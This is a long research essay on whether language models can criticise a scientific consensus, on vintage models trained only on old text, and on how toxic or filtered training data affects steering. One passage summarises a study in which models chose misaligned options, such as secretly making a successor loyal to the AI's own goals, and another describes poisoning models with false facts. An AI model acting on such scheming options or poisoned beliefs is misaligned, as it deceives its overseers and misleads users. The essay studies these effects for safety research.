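In mathematics, a model can be a useful critic even if only one in a thousand of its proposed refutations is correct, as long as a computer can check each one quickly. A historian given a thousand proposed errors in the standard account of a war would have to visit archives to test them, and might never settle some of them.

One valid counterexample is also enough to refute a mathematical conjecture, whereas a sound objection in geology or medicine may not refute the main claim. Wegener's critics were right that the forces he proposed were too weak to move continents, but continents do move. A patient who recovers without a drug doesn't show that the drug is useless. Critics in these fields have to weigh each piece of evidence, which a proof checker can't do.

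The persuasion experiments illustrate the danger, because GPT-4o could support a false theory with mostly true statements, and a doctor who checked them one at a time would find little to reject. Hussain and Nielbo's results are consistent with this, since reasoning improved both resistance and receptivity only where models could derive the answer. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, models were also less likely to adopt peers' wrong answers in subjects where they were more accurate.

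Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025) argue in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* that skill in mathematics doesn't transfer to scientific argument. In one task, models read sentences from authors' replies to peer reviewers and classified each as agreeing, disputing the point or not arguing at all. OpenAI's o3 was right 49.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 32.5% of the time, which is about what guessing would give. Both were right around 86% of the time when judging whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim.

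Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona also conclude that models can summarise arguments but fail badly at writing rebuttals. Their evidence is weaker, because they scored rebuttals by similarity to what the real authors wrote, and a good reply might make different points. On their measure of similarity in meaning, o3 scored slightly higher for rebuttals than for summaries of reviews. The models they tested are also more than a year old. The study gives a reason not to assume that success in mathematics carries over to other sciences, but it is only limited evidence of how well current models criticise work in those fields.

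### The charge of mainstream bias

People often complain that models favour mainstream positions more than the evidence warrants. There is good reason to expect this, since widely held views appear more often in training text and raters who share those views will reward them further.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found a related tendency to repeat the best-known answers. When asked ten times for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, leading models gave only Euclid's, though mathematicians know at least 200. When asked to write about a famous physicist, models named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list in 100 attempts, most often Einstein. The firm default positions in *MILLSTONE* and Claude's denial that the Jacobian conjecture had been disproved are further evidence that models favour standard answers.

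Much of this may be harmless or even correct. Euclid's proof is valid, so a model that repeats it omits other proofs but makes no error. Most accepted claims in a mature science are right, and a model that treated them all as doubtful would be wrong far more often than one that accepted them.

A preference for accepted claims becomes a bias when it is stronger than the field's record supports. In the earlier example, 5% of accepted claims were wrong, and a fairly strong objection raised the chance that a claim was wrong to 34%. A model that started from 1% instead of 5% would reach only 9% after the same objection. It would dismiss many good criticisms but still be right about most claims, so its overall accuracy would hardly reveal the problem.

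Defenders of the models can also reply that users only have to ask for other views. Kirsten and colleagues recovered some of the missing variety by requesting alternatives, and the models in *MILLSTONE* shifted their positions when the prompt included arguments. The mathematical refutations show that a model trained on a consensus can still overturn it.

These replies are stronger against the claim that models cannot depart from the mainstream than against the claim that they seldom do so unprompted. Kirsten and colleagues still found a substantial gap after asking for alternatives, and a student who doesn't know that a theory has rivals won't think to ask about them. The model that refuted the 3SUM hypothesis wasn't asked to attack it, but it was working on a problem for which the hypothesis mattered, with far more computation than an ordinary chat uses.

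Measuring the bias outside mathematics would require accepted claims that later proved wrong, such as geologists' belief in sunken land bridges. A current model was trained on texts that report how the dispute over land bridges ended, so its criticism of them may only repeat those texts. Models trained only on texts from before the dispute ended avoid this problem.

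## Whether a model that knows only an old consensus can criticise it

English text from before 1913 includes work by many geologists who thought the continents stayed in place, and almost nothing about continental drift. If a model trained only on that text generated an argument that the continents had moved, the argument could hardly be copied from Wegener, whose book first appeared in English in 1924.

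A model's knowledge cutoff is the last date its training text covers. Researchers have recently trained several models with deliberately old cutoffs, which some of them call vintage models. Such a model can express a view that later evidence discredited by default, without playing someone from the past. For example, Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that talkie, a model trained on text up to the end of 1930, predicted that talking pictures would never replace silent films.

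Hollywood had largely switched to sound by 1930, so talkie's answer was already out of date at the model's training cutoff. A model learns from text written in all periods before its cutoff, so its default answer may reflect the consensus of an earlier decade.

### What role-play leaves in place

The truth-probe experiments suggested that a modern model playing a Victorian can defend the aether while still representing it as false. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, point out that telling a current model to act as if it had an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly. A model playing a banker in 1928 might advise against buying shares because it knows about the crash of 1929, even if it doesn't mention the crash.

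A model can also appear to judge a theory when it is only remembering it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model on pairs of rival scientific explanations, asking which one was a reinterpretation. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory, which kept the aether. The model was right 87% of the time when the prompt used the real names. When the researchers replaced the names but kept the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data, it was right 48% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It still got the relativity pair right every time, because one of the formulas is recognisable under any names.

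Forgetting the history can't fully explain the drop. Accuracy also fell, from 83% to 25%, on the two of the five cases that the researchers had made up, so the names themselves probably contained clues.

### Building a model that stops at a date

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, an English model. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger one, and *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes one for classical Chinese.

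| Model | Period of the text | Amount of text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 54 billion tokens | 7.24 billion |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 260 billion tokens | 13 billion |
| Lüshi-1840 | Up to about 1840 | 1.28 billion characters | 0.98 billion |

All three are small by current standards, since developers now train models on trillions of tokens.

Old books often contain text added later. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library, and some of the scans include ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and notes about donors. Luo and colleagues used a set of rules to remove these and stray web addresses.

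Liu had a harder problem because the open collections of old Chinese books don't record when the books were written. He first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, which put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. When Liu gave the model trained on these books a list of emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, it continued with the next one. For his second attempt, he used a modern language model to sort most of the books using their titles, categories and opening characters, and a program to delete paragraphs that mentioned later reigns or modern scholars.

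Turning such a model into a chatbot can reintroduce modern ideas, because ordinary example conversations contain modern knowledge and a modern style. To avoid this, TypewriterLM was trained on answers that used only words from an old source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected any answer that broke this rule. The larger of the two training sets had 287,860 questions and answers.

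The developers of talkie started with material from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used DPO, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging the answers, and fine-tuned talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues accept that this makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after the training. The base model is therefore a better subject than the chatbot for testing what someone could have worked out in 1930.

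### How well the cutoffs hold

The simplest check is to ask the model about later events. An early 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could state that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

Researchers also measure how much a description of an event surprises a model:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length of description in bytes

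A model's surprise at a description is measured in bits per byte. If it gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2^−120, its surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. Across a set of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, TypewriterLM's surprise rose for events after its cutoff, while a modern Llama model's stayed comparatively flat. For talkie, surprise rose most for events of the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off.

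Some texts are harder for every model to predict, so Liu divided Lüshi-1840's surprise by a modern model's. He tested both models on a history of the Qing dynasty that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927. The ratio was 0.958 for passages about events up to 1820 and 1.326 for passages about events after 1840, an increase of 38%. Four modern models showed almost no increase.

However, the rise began before 1840, because the court records in the training text mostly end in 1820. When Liu trained smaller models, adding later court records reduced the rise from 33% to 16%. The test therefore measures how much of a period's text a model was trained on, and it can miss small leaks of later text. Liu found at least four books in the training text that seem to date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor, but none of his tests on the model revealed them. Such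 leaks matter when testing whether a model can criticise an old consensus, because a single paragraph could give away a later discovery.

### Looking for a moving Earth

*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026) tests whether a model trained on Earth-centred astronomy would ever suggest that the Earth moves. De Bernardis trained a model of 110 million parameters from scratch on 2,851 general texts from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books. He then trained a copy further on astronomy from before Copernicus, including Ptolemy's *Almagest* and Aristotle's *De Caelo*. He filtered both sets of texts to remove passages about Copernicus, Galileo and the Earth's orbit.

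Each model continued each of 112 unfinished sentences 15 times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the continuations. The model trained on the old astronomy mentioned a moving Earth in 5.7% of its continuations. One included the phrase "the whole earth moves on its axis", but the rest of the passage made little sense.

This was not a discovery, as De Bernardis accepts. The model not trained on the old astronomy mentioned a moving Earth more often, in 8.3% of its continuations. Its general texts included fairly recent books, so leaked modern knowledge is a likely source. A model trained on the old astronomy could also have picked up the idea from Aristotle and Ptolemy, who both describe a moving Earth in order to reject it.

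Training on the old astronomy reduced the small model's clearly Earth-centred continuations from 3.3% to 1.9%, while the share with no definite position rose from 41% to 55%. The model had picked up the cautious phrasing of medieval scholars, such as "it would seem".

De Bernardis also fine-tuned a modern model, Qwen2.5 7B, on the same astronomy. He separated the way it explained things, such as with celestial spheres or with orbits, from what it said about the Earth:

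| Qwen2.5 7B | Premodern explanation | Earth-centred, among those | Moving Earth, among those | Earth-centred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.9% | 24.3% | 12.7% | 8.2% |
| After 500 steps | 64.5% | 22.7% | 3.9% | 14.6% |
| After 1,000 steps | 65.4% | 23.5% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Almost no modern-style continuation was Earth-centred, so the overall Earth-centred share is roughly the first column multiplied by the second. This is 0.309 × 0.243, or 7.5%, for the original model and 15.4% after 1,000 steps. Fine-tuning doubled the first factor and hardly changed the second. In the sum over authors, it gave medieval astronomers more weight but left their support for a central Earth about the same.

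Their other opinions did change, since premodern continuations supporting a moving Earth nearly disappeared. The original model's old-fashioned voices may have included astronomers who wrote after Copernicus, and the fine-tuning may have narrowed them to earlier astronomers.

The fine-tuned Qwen's answers can't show whether a model could work out heliocentrism on its own. De Bernardis explains in a blog post, *can a language model discover heliocentrism*, that any Sun-centred answer might come from modern astronomy that the fine-tuning failed to remove.

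### Explaining why the old physics fails

GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion parameters, comes closer to a test of whether a model can criticise the consensus it learned. Its developer used reinforcement learning to train one version to explain why nineteenth-century physics can't account for observations such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. That version scored 0.58 on a physics test, according to its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, and a later version did better.

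The prompts gave the model the observations that turned out to matter, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to pick them out from many other puzzles. The person or system that scored the explanations presumably used knowledge of modern physics, so the training could have pushed the model towards the later theory without stating it. There is also some leakage. According to the card for another version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model's training text includes some material from after 1900. Even without these problems, explaining why a given observation conflicts with a theory is closer to applying a known objection than to finding a new one.

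Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models could learn the programming language Python, which was entirely absent from their training text. They put several example programs in the prompt and gave each model 100 attempts at each new problem. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than modern ones, though their results improved slowly with model size. Every correct program from a vintage model was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most impressive case, talkie saw a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward by five, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

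### Why failure is hard to interpret

Leakage of later text into the training data can make a vintage model falsely appear able to criticise an old theory, but it can't explain why a model fails to do so. The more likely causes of failure are the model's size, the quality of its training text and something missing from language models in general.

Size probably explains much of these models' difficulty in criticising an old consensus. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions where guessing would score about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 43.3% and talkie 55.8%, compared with 77.4% for a modern model of only 4 billion parameters. A model that struggles with school science is unlikely to find an error that professional physicists missed.

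Some of those questions assume knowledge that nobody had in 1913 or 1930. To allow for this, Levine and colleagues built a modern twin of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation but trained on web pages. Removing anachronistic questions roughly halved the gap between the two models, which performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic.

Poor text quality probably accounts for some of the rest. In controlled tests, models trained on old books transcribed by conventional software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Cleaning can't restore what was never printed or hasn't survived, including doubts that scientists expressed only in conversation, which are among the things a critic would most want to know.

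Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at proofs, but lack a mechanism for inventing new explanations. Zahavy's main example is general relativity, because Einstein had very little data. The AI refutations in mathematics don't settle whether Zahavy is right, since they are proofs and counterexamples, which the argument allows for.

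If Zahavy is right, larger vintage models will fail as well. If size is the main obstacle, they should improve, as they slowly did at Python. The modern twin offers another check. Researchers could give both models a flawed theory that neither has read about, and if both missed the flaw, the old cutoff would not be to blame. (The comparison would be imperfect, because the twin also learned from a different kind of text.)

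There may not be enough old text to settle the question by training larger models. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens of it, enough for a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT. The models that have refuted mathematical conjectures are far more capable. For now, the failures of vintage models are weak evidence about what a model as capable as today's best could do with only the knowledge of 1913.

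### Modern models speaking for the past

A historian who wants to hear the losing side of an old dispute may care more about whether a model represents that side accurately than about whether it has a clean training-data cutoff. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares vintage and modern models on 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context. One asks how a nationalist Indian historian would have described, in 1922, the British politician Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. The historian wrote that Indians had introduced Western education themselves, before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers, taken from an 1882 colonial government report, credits Macaulay.

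One scoring method checks whether a model assigns the real answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. On questions like this, talkie's base model did so 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for its modern twin. Some of that advantage comes from style, because a model trained on web pages assigns modern phrasing a higher probability regardless of content.

The ranking reversed when the models had to write their own answers. On a scale where real period texts average 90, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and talkie's chat version 32.9. Claude models judged the answers, but comparisons with human readers supported the scores. The best modern models also matched the style of a given year more closely. GPT-6 Astra's answers seemed about 4 years too late on average. Talkie's seemed about 13 years too late, probably because more of its training text comes from the later decades.

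Modern models still exaggerate when they write Victorian characters, who say "thee" and "thou" where real Victorians would not. The women are also too pious. Fine-tuning reduces some of this, and *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) had suggested it might become part of the solution. When Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on period text, its score for sounding like a human writer rose from 11.9 to 88.4, but its score for filling gaps in old passages fell from 65.6 to 38.9.

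The reasoning models could often recognise their own poor answers. When Underwood and colleagues showed them one beside the real answer, the models chose the real one between 71% and 84% of the time. A historian could therefore ask a model to write several versions of an argument and to reject the ones that sound like pastiche.

A model scores well on this test by giving answers that a writer of the time might have given, so a good score is not evidence that it can criticise the science of the period. A model playing a physicist of 1880 would lose marks for pointing out a flaw in the aether theory that nobody had yet noticed.

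## Whether discredited material in the training data makes a model easier to steer

Developers of vintage models leave out everything written after a certain date. Developers of ordinary models also leave out some text, often because it is toxic (insulting, hateful or threatening). A model learns to write the kinds of text in its training data, so removing insults should make it politer. But a model that has seen few insults may represent them poorly, which may make it hard to suppress the ones it still writes.

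This suggests a more specific version of the claim that a wider repertoire makes a model easier to steer. A model trained on a lot of one kind of text may represent it more distinctly, so that developers can steer the model away from it with less damage to everything else the model does. If so, a developer who wanted a chatbot to avoid flat-Earth arguments by default would do better to leave flat-Earth books in the training data. Most of the evidence concerns toxic text, which differs from discredited theories in ways that matter here.

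### Crowded directions

A model has far more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions. Their directions therefore can't all be at right angles, and changing one concept also changes others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measure this crowding for each feature (their word for a concept with its own direction):

entanglement of feature i = largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

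Each v is a direction of length 1. The product of two directions is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line. The formula ignores the sign because opposite directions are just as hard to change separately as identical ones.

A model can give one feature more room only by leaving less for others. Suppose it has to fit three features into a flat plane. If it spaces their lines evenly, 60 degrees apart, each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If it instead puts two of the lines 20 degrees apart and the third at 80 degrees to both, the third feature's entanglement falls to 0.17, but that of the other two rises to 0.94.

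A result called the Welch bound gives a minimum for the most entangled feature when N features share M dimensions:

highest entanglement ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

With three features in two dimensions, this is √(1/4), or 0.5, which the even spacing achieves. With 12 features in four dimensions, it is √(8/44), or about 0.43. (No arrangement of 12 directions quite reaches that figure, and the best possible one gives 0.5.)

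Li and colleagues trained a tiny network with four dimensions on sequences from three generators. Each generator arranged the same four symbols in its own pattern, so the network had to represent 12 combinations of generator and symbol. When one generator supplied little of the data, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, the entanglement of its features fell sharply towards the average for the other features, about 0.8.

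More data therefore made a rare feature about as distinct as the common ones, but not more distinct. The average of 0.8 is far above the minimum, so the network didn't use its limited space very efficiently.

### Steering along a direction

Crowding matters for activation steering, which in this case subtracts a direction:

new activity = old activity − strength × toxicity direction

If the toxicity direction has a dot product of 0.8 with the direction for medical language, for example, pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units away from medical language. If the dot product is 0.3, it moves only 3 units away from medical language.

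Li and colleagues used a steering method called inference-time intervention. They trained a probe on the activity of each attention head to tell toxic text from harmless text, chose the 30 heads with the most accurate probes, and shifted the activity of those heads as the model generated text. They tried three strengths for the shift, always with 30 heads.

### Adding 4chan to the training text

To test the idea on a real language model, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, from scratch. All the versions had the same amount of clean web text. To this they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abusive content, in steps of 5% from 0% to 25%. They trained each version twice.

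The probes were more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The average gain across heads was only about one percentage point, but more heads had very accurate probes, and steering uses those heads. The models with more 4chan text were also better at classifying statements as toxic when asked. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed, but these were only 31% to 33%, and guessing scores 25%, so they had little room to fall.

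Without any treatment, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 20%. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model, using the average score from an automatic toxicity rater (0 to 100) on two sets of prompts. The prompting rows add an instruction to be respectful and unbiased. The last column is the model's loss on ordinary web text, where a higher number means worse prediction:

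| Model and treatment | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, prompting | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, prompting | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
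| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

With no treatment to reduce toxicity, the 10% model was more toxic than the clean one. It was less toxic than the clean model under every treatment, including a plain instruction, though on the second set of prompts, medium steering of the 10% model scored slightly worse than strong steering of the clean one.

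The figures only partly support the idea that steering does less damage. At the same strength, steering harmed the 10% model at least as much as the clean one. Strong steering raised the 10% model's loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. The probability that the 10% model gave the actual next token fell from about 7.3% to about 4%, while the clean model's fell from 7.4% to 5.6%.

But the 10% model needed less steering. On ToxiGen, weak steering brought its toxicity score to 16.3 with a loss of 2.65, while strong steering brought the clean model only to 19.8 with a loss of 2.88. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the advantage nearly disappears at lower levels of toxicity, and both models had a similar loss (2.85 or 2.88) at a score of 13 or 14. Some of the lowest scores may come from muddled text that contains no recognisable insult.

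Preference training gives cleaner evidence because it did little damage to either model. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen with a loss of 2.71, and the 10% model scored 27.5 with a loss of 2.73. The difference was much smaller after supervised fine-tuning, when the clean model scored 39.3 and the 10% model 37.6.

When the share of 4chan text went above 10%, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered clean model. After DPO, the best share was 10% on one set of prompts and 15% on the other. The tiny network gives no reason to expect this rise in toxicity, and Li and colleagues leave open how the amount of data relates to steerability. Perhaps the representation stops improving beyond some point, while the toxicity that steering has to remove keeps growing.

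### Is distinctness the reason?

The 4chan posts differ from clean web text in slang and subject matter as well as toxicity, so the experiment alone can't show that a clearer representation of toxicity caused the result. Other work supports parts of the explanation. Merullo (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that models were much more likely to represent a relation such as "capital of" as a simple direction when its subjects and objects often appeared together in the training text. The link was strong enough to estimate a term's frequency in the training data from a model's internal activity.

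In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They trained some models only on safe text, and others also on harmful text that they had rewritten to explain the danger, turned into refusals or tagged with a warning marker. They introduced this modified text at the start of training or after 20% or 60% of it. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe.

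The models that saw the tagged text from the start of training separated safe from harmful content most clearly. They were also the easiest to steer with a method that generates several continuations at once and drops those most likely to lead to the warning marker. With ordinary sampling, however, models that first saw the tagged text later were safer, even though they separated the two kinds of content less clearly. The harmful text came with explanations and labels, unlike raw posts from 4chan.

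Developers may not need toxic pretraining data to get a more distinct representation of toxicity. *CausalDetox* (2026) describes fine-tuning 18 attention heads of Llama 3 8B to concentrate the causes of toxic writing in them. The fine-tuning alone lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.25 to 0.22, and adding steering lowered it to 0.17 with hardly any loss of fluency.

### When leaving text out works better

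Filtering can be very effective at keeping technical knowledge out of a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text from which they had removed documents about dangerous biology. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects.

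This ignorance was hard to undo, even when the researchers trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. By contrast, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can typically undo safeguards added after pretraining. In terms of the three grades of availability, the knowledge was close to absent, whereas the views that one-sided fine-tuning had suppressed were only latent.

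But the filtered models could still read and apply facts they hadn't learned in training. When a prompt included a passage containing the answer, they answered about as well as the unfiltered model.

A model also has to respond sensibly to questions about subjects left out of its training data. Li and colleagues' results might suggest that a model must be trained on a subject before it can learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens, which they replaced with a blank marker.

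Removing individual tokens was much more thorough than removing whole documents. Among the largest models, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as a token-filtered model, compared with about 1/30 to match a document-filtered one. The token-filtered models could still write medical words but rarely used them correctly. For example, one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

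Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer other questions normally. The model without medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and hardly ever refused ordinary ones. The model without medical documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Removing a subject can therefore make refusal easier to teach, but this depends heavily on how developers remove it.

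They argue that this doesn't contradict the results on toxicity. A filtered model can recognize a medical question by the words it has barely learned to use. It can't recognize insults this way, because they are made of ordinary words that are common in clean text. However, the filtered models were poor at telling unfamiliar subjects apart, such as neurology and infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily train them to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

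### Good examples and bad ones

Developers can also add text that shows the behaviour they want. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether writing about AI in the training data affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. Much of this writing describes machines that deceive people or seize power. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave them scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the AI's own goals.

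For some models they filtered out most writing about AI. For others they kept it and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The scenarios in the second column had no matching synthetic documents, and the last column repeats the first set after supervised fine-tuning and DPO:

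| Training text | Base model | Base model, unmatched scenarios | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Unfiltered, plus good behaviour | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Unfiltered, plus bad behaviour | 51% | 40% | 27% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Many of the added documents described an AI that considered the misaligned option and explained why it rejected that option, so the models learned about bad behaviour along with reasons against it. Doing both helped the base model a little more than adding good examples alone, but made little difference after post-training.

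The last row resembles the 4chan results. The model trained on extra documents showing bad behaviour throughout pretraining started out slightly worse than the unfiltered model but was better after the same post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that the mechanism Li and colleagues describe may be responsible. However, when they added the same kind of documents only near the end of pretraining, the post-trained models chose the misaligned option about 45% of the time, well above the unfiltered model's 35%. Late exposure may change what a model predicts about AI without leaving enough training for a clearer representation to form. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance could also explain part of the difference.

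### Knowledge, manner and the purpose of steering

O'Brien and colleagues reconcile the studies by distinguishing propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text, from precise knowledge. A model can work out how to be rude from general knowledge of language and people, but not the details of a laboratory method, which appear in only a few documents. They therefore expect filtering to work for knowledge but be less reliable for propensities.

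The distinction explains a lot, but filtering did reduce a propensity in two of these studies. Before any treatment, the clean Olmo model was less toxic than the 10% model, and the filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* was less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Filtering seems to improve a model's default behavior, while exposure to the unfiltered material can make the model respond better to later steering. A developer who releases a base model without further training therefore has reason to filter, but one who plans to steer the model or train it further may have reason not to.

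The purpose of steering matters too. A model only has to recognise medical questions to refuse them. To avoid insults while still discussing an ethnic group, it has to distinguish two uses of the same words, which takes examples of both. Arguing for a view requires still more, since the model needs the view's content. A model with no medical knowledge may be easy to train to refuse medical questions, but nobody could steer it into giving good medical advice without supplying the facts.

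### From insults to heterodox opinions

All these studies steered models away from something, whereas a historian who wants the case for the aether needs to steer a model towards it. A clear direction for a view could in principle be used for both, since adding it should do the opposite of subtracting it. But Li and colleagues didn't test whether their 10% model was better at producing convincing 4chan posts on request.

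Voicing a discredited view takes both a manner of speaking and particular knowledge. Almost any model could write that the Earth is flat in the tone of someone who distrusts experts. But a model that had never seen flat-Earth writing would probably not know Rowbotham's report of the boat on the canal. Filtering out such writing would then remove the best material for the argument while leaving the model able to imitate the attitude. The open-book results suggest that a user could partly remedy this by putting a flat-Earth pamphlet in the prompt.

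Toxicity is also recognisable across many subjects, so a single direction can capture much of it. Heterodox views such as Wegener's and Rowbotham's have less in common. If a model learned one direction for "rejected by experts", steering away from it could suppress good dissent along with bad. Partisanship is a much more familiar division of opinion, yet the partisan direction in Tam's model didn't capture all of it.

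A false theory may be especially hard for a model to distinguish from a true one when it is consistent. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) reports on small models trained on mathematical problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models of every size tested in that comparison showed no preference for the correct solution. The aether theory was consistent enough to convince most physicists, so a model might represent it clearly but need other evidence, such as who defends it today, to represent it as false.

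False claims also carry a risk that insults don't: a model may act on them. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". A separate program then picked a country's capital from eight cards using only the model's yes-or-no answers. In direct tests the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time, but the program picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. Some facts that passed the direct test still led to wrong picks, and later training on the truth restored the facts but didn't fully correct the picks.

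They also trained a model on Facebook posts that exaggerated the number of arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. In some answers it repeated the story without the false number. This training was more concentrated than a few flat-Earth books among billions of web pages would be. But the result shows that a developer who adds discredited material needs to check more than whether the model answers direct questions correctly.

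For now, the toxicity results are a reason not to assume that removing discredited views makes a model easier to control. They are only weak evidence that adding such views would make it better at voicing or avoiding them.

### An experiment that would test it

A direct test could follow Li and colleagues' design, but replace the 4chan text with writing in favour of one discredited theory. Researchers would keep the clean text fixed and add different amounts of this writing, from 0% to 20%. It would be useful to test an invented theory as well as a real one, because no web page would mention the invented one, so the 0% model would have seen nothing about it. Comparison models would get the same amounts of extra text about an accepted theory, written in a similar style, to separate the effect of the view from the effect of more data.

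*Layer of Truth* (2025) offers a way to follow the models' beliefs during training. It pairs each true statement with a plausible false one, varies the share of false statements from 10% to 100%, and tracks which of the two the model prefers. The method would need adapting, because the paper adds the statements to a model that has already finished pretraining. The researchers should also vary when the material appears, because *Alignment Pretraining* found a difference between early and late exposure.

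After identical post-training, each model would argue for the theory against objections absent from its training text, answer ordinary questions without bringing the theory in, and make practical decisions that depend on whether the theory is true. The researchers would compare steering methods at equal loss on ordinary text, since comparing them at equal steering strength was misleading in the 4chan experiment. If the hypothesis is right, models trained on more of the material should be better both at arguing for the theory and at setting it aside, though the benefit may peak at some share of the training data.

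The experiment would be feasible at a small scale, since each of Li and colleagues' training runs took less than 12 hours on 16 processors. The most useful comparison would be to put a long pamphlet for the theory in the 0% model's prompt. If that model then argued as well as the others, their advantage would come from having the arguments available. A developer could then leave the material out of training and supply it when a user asks.
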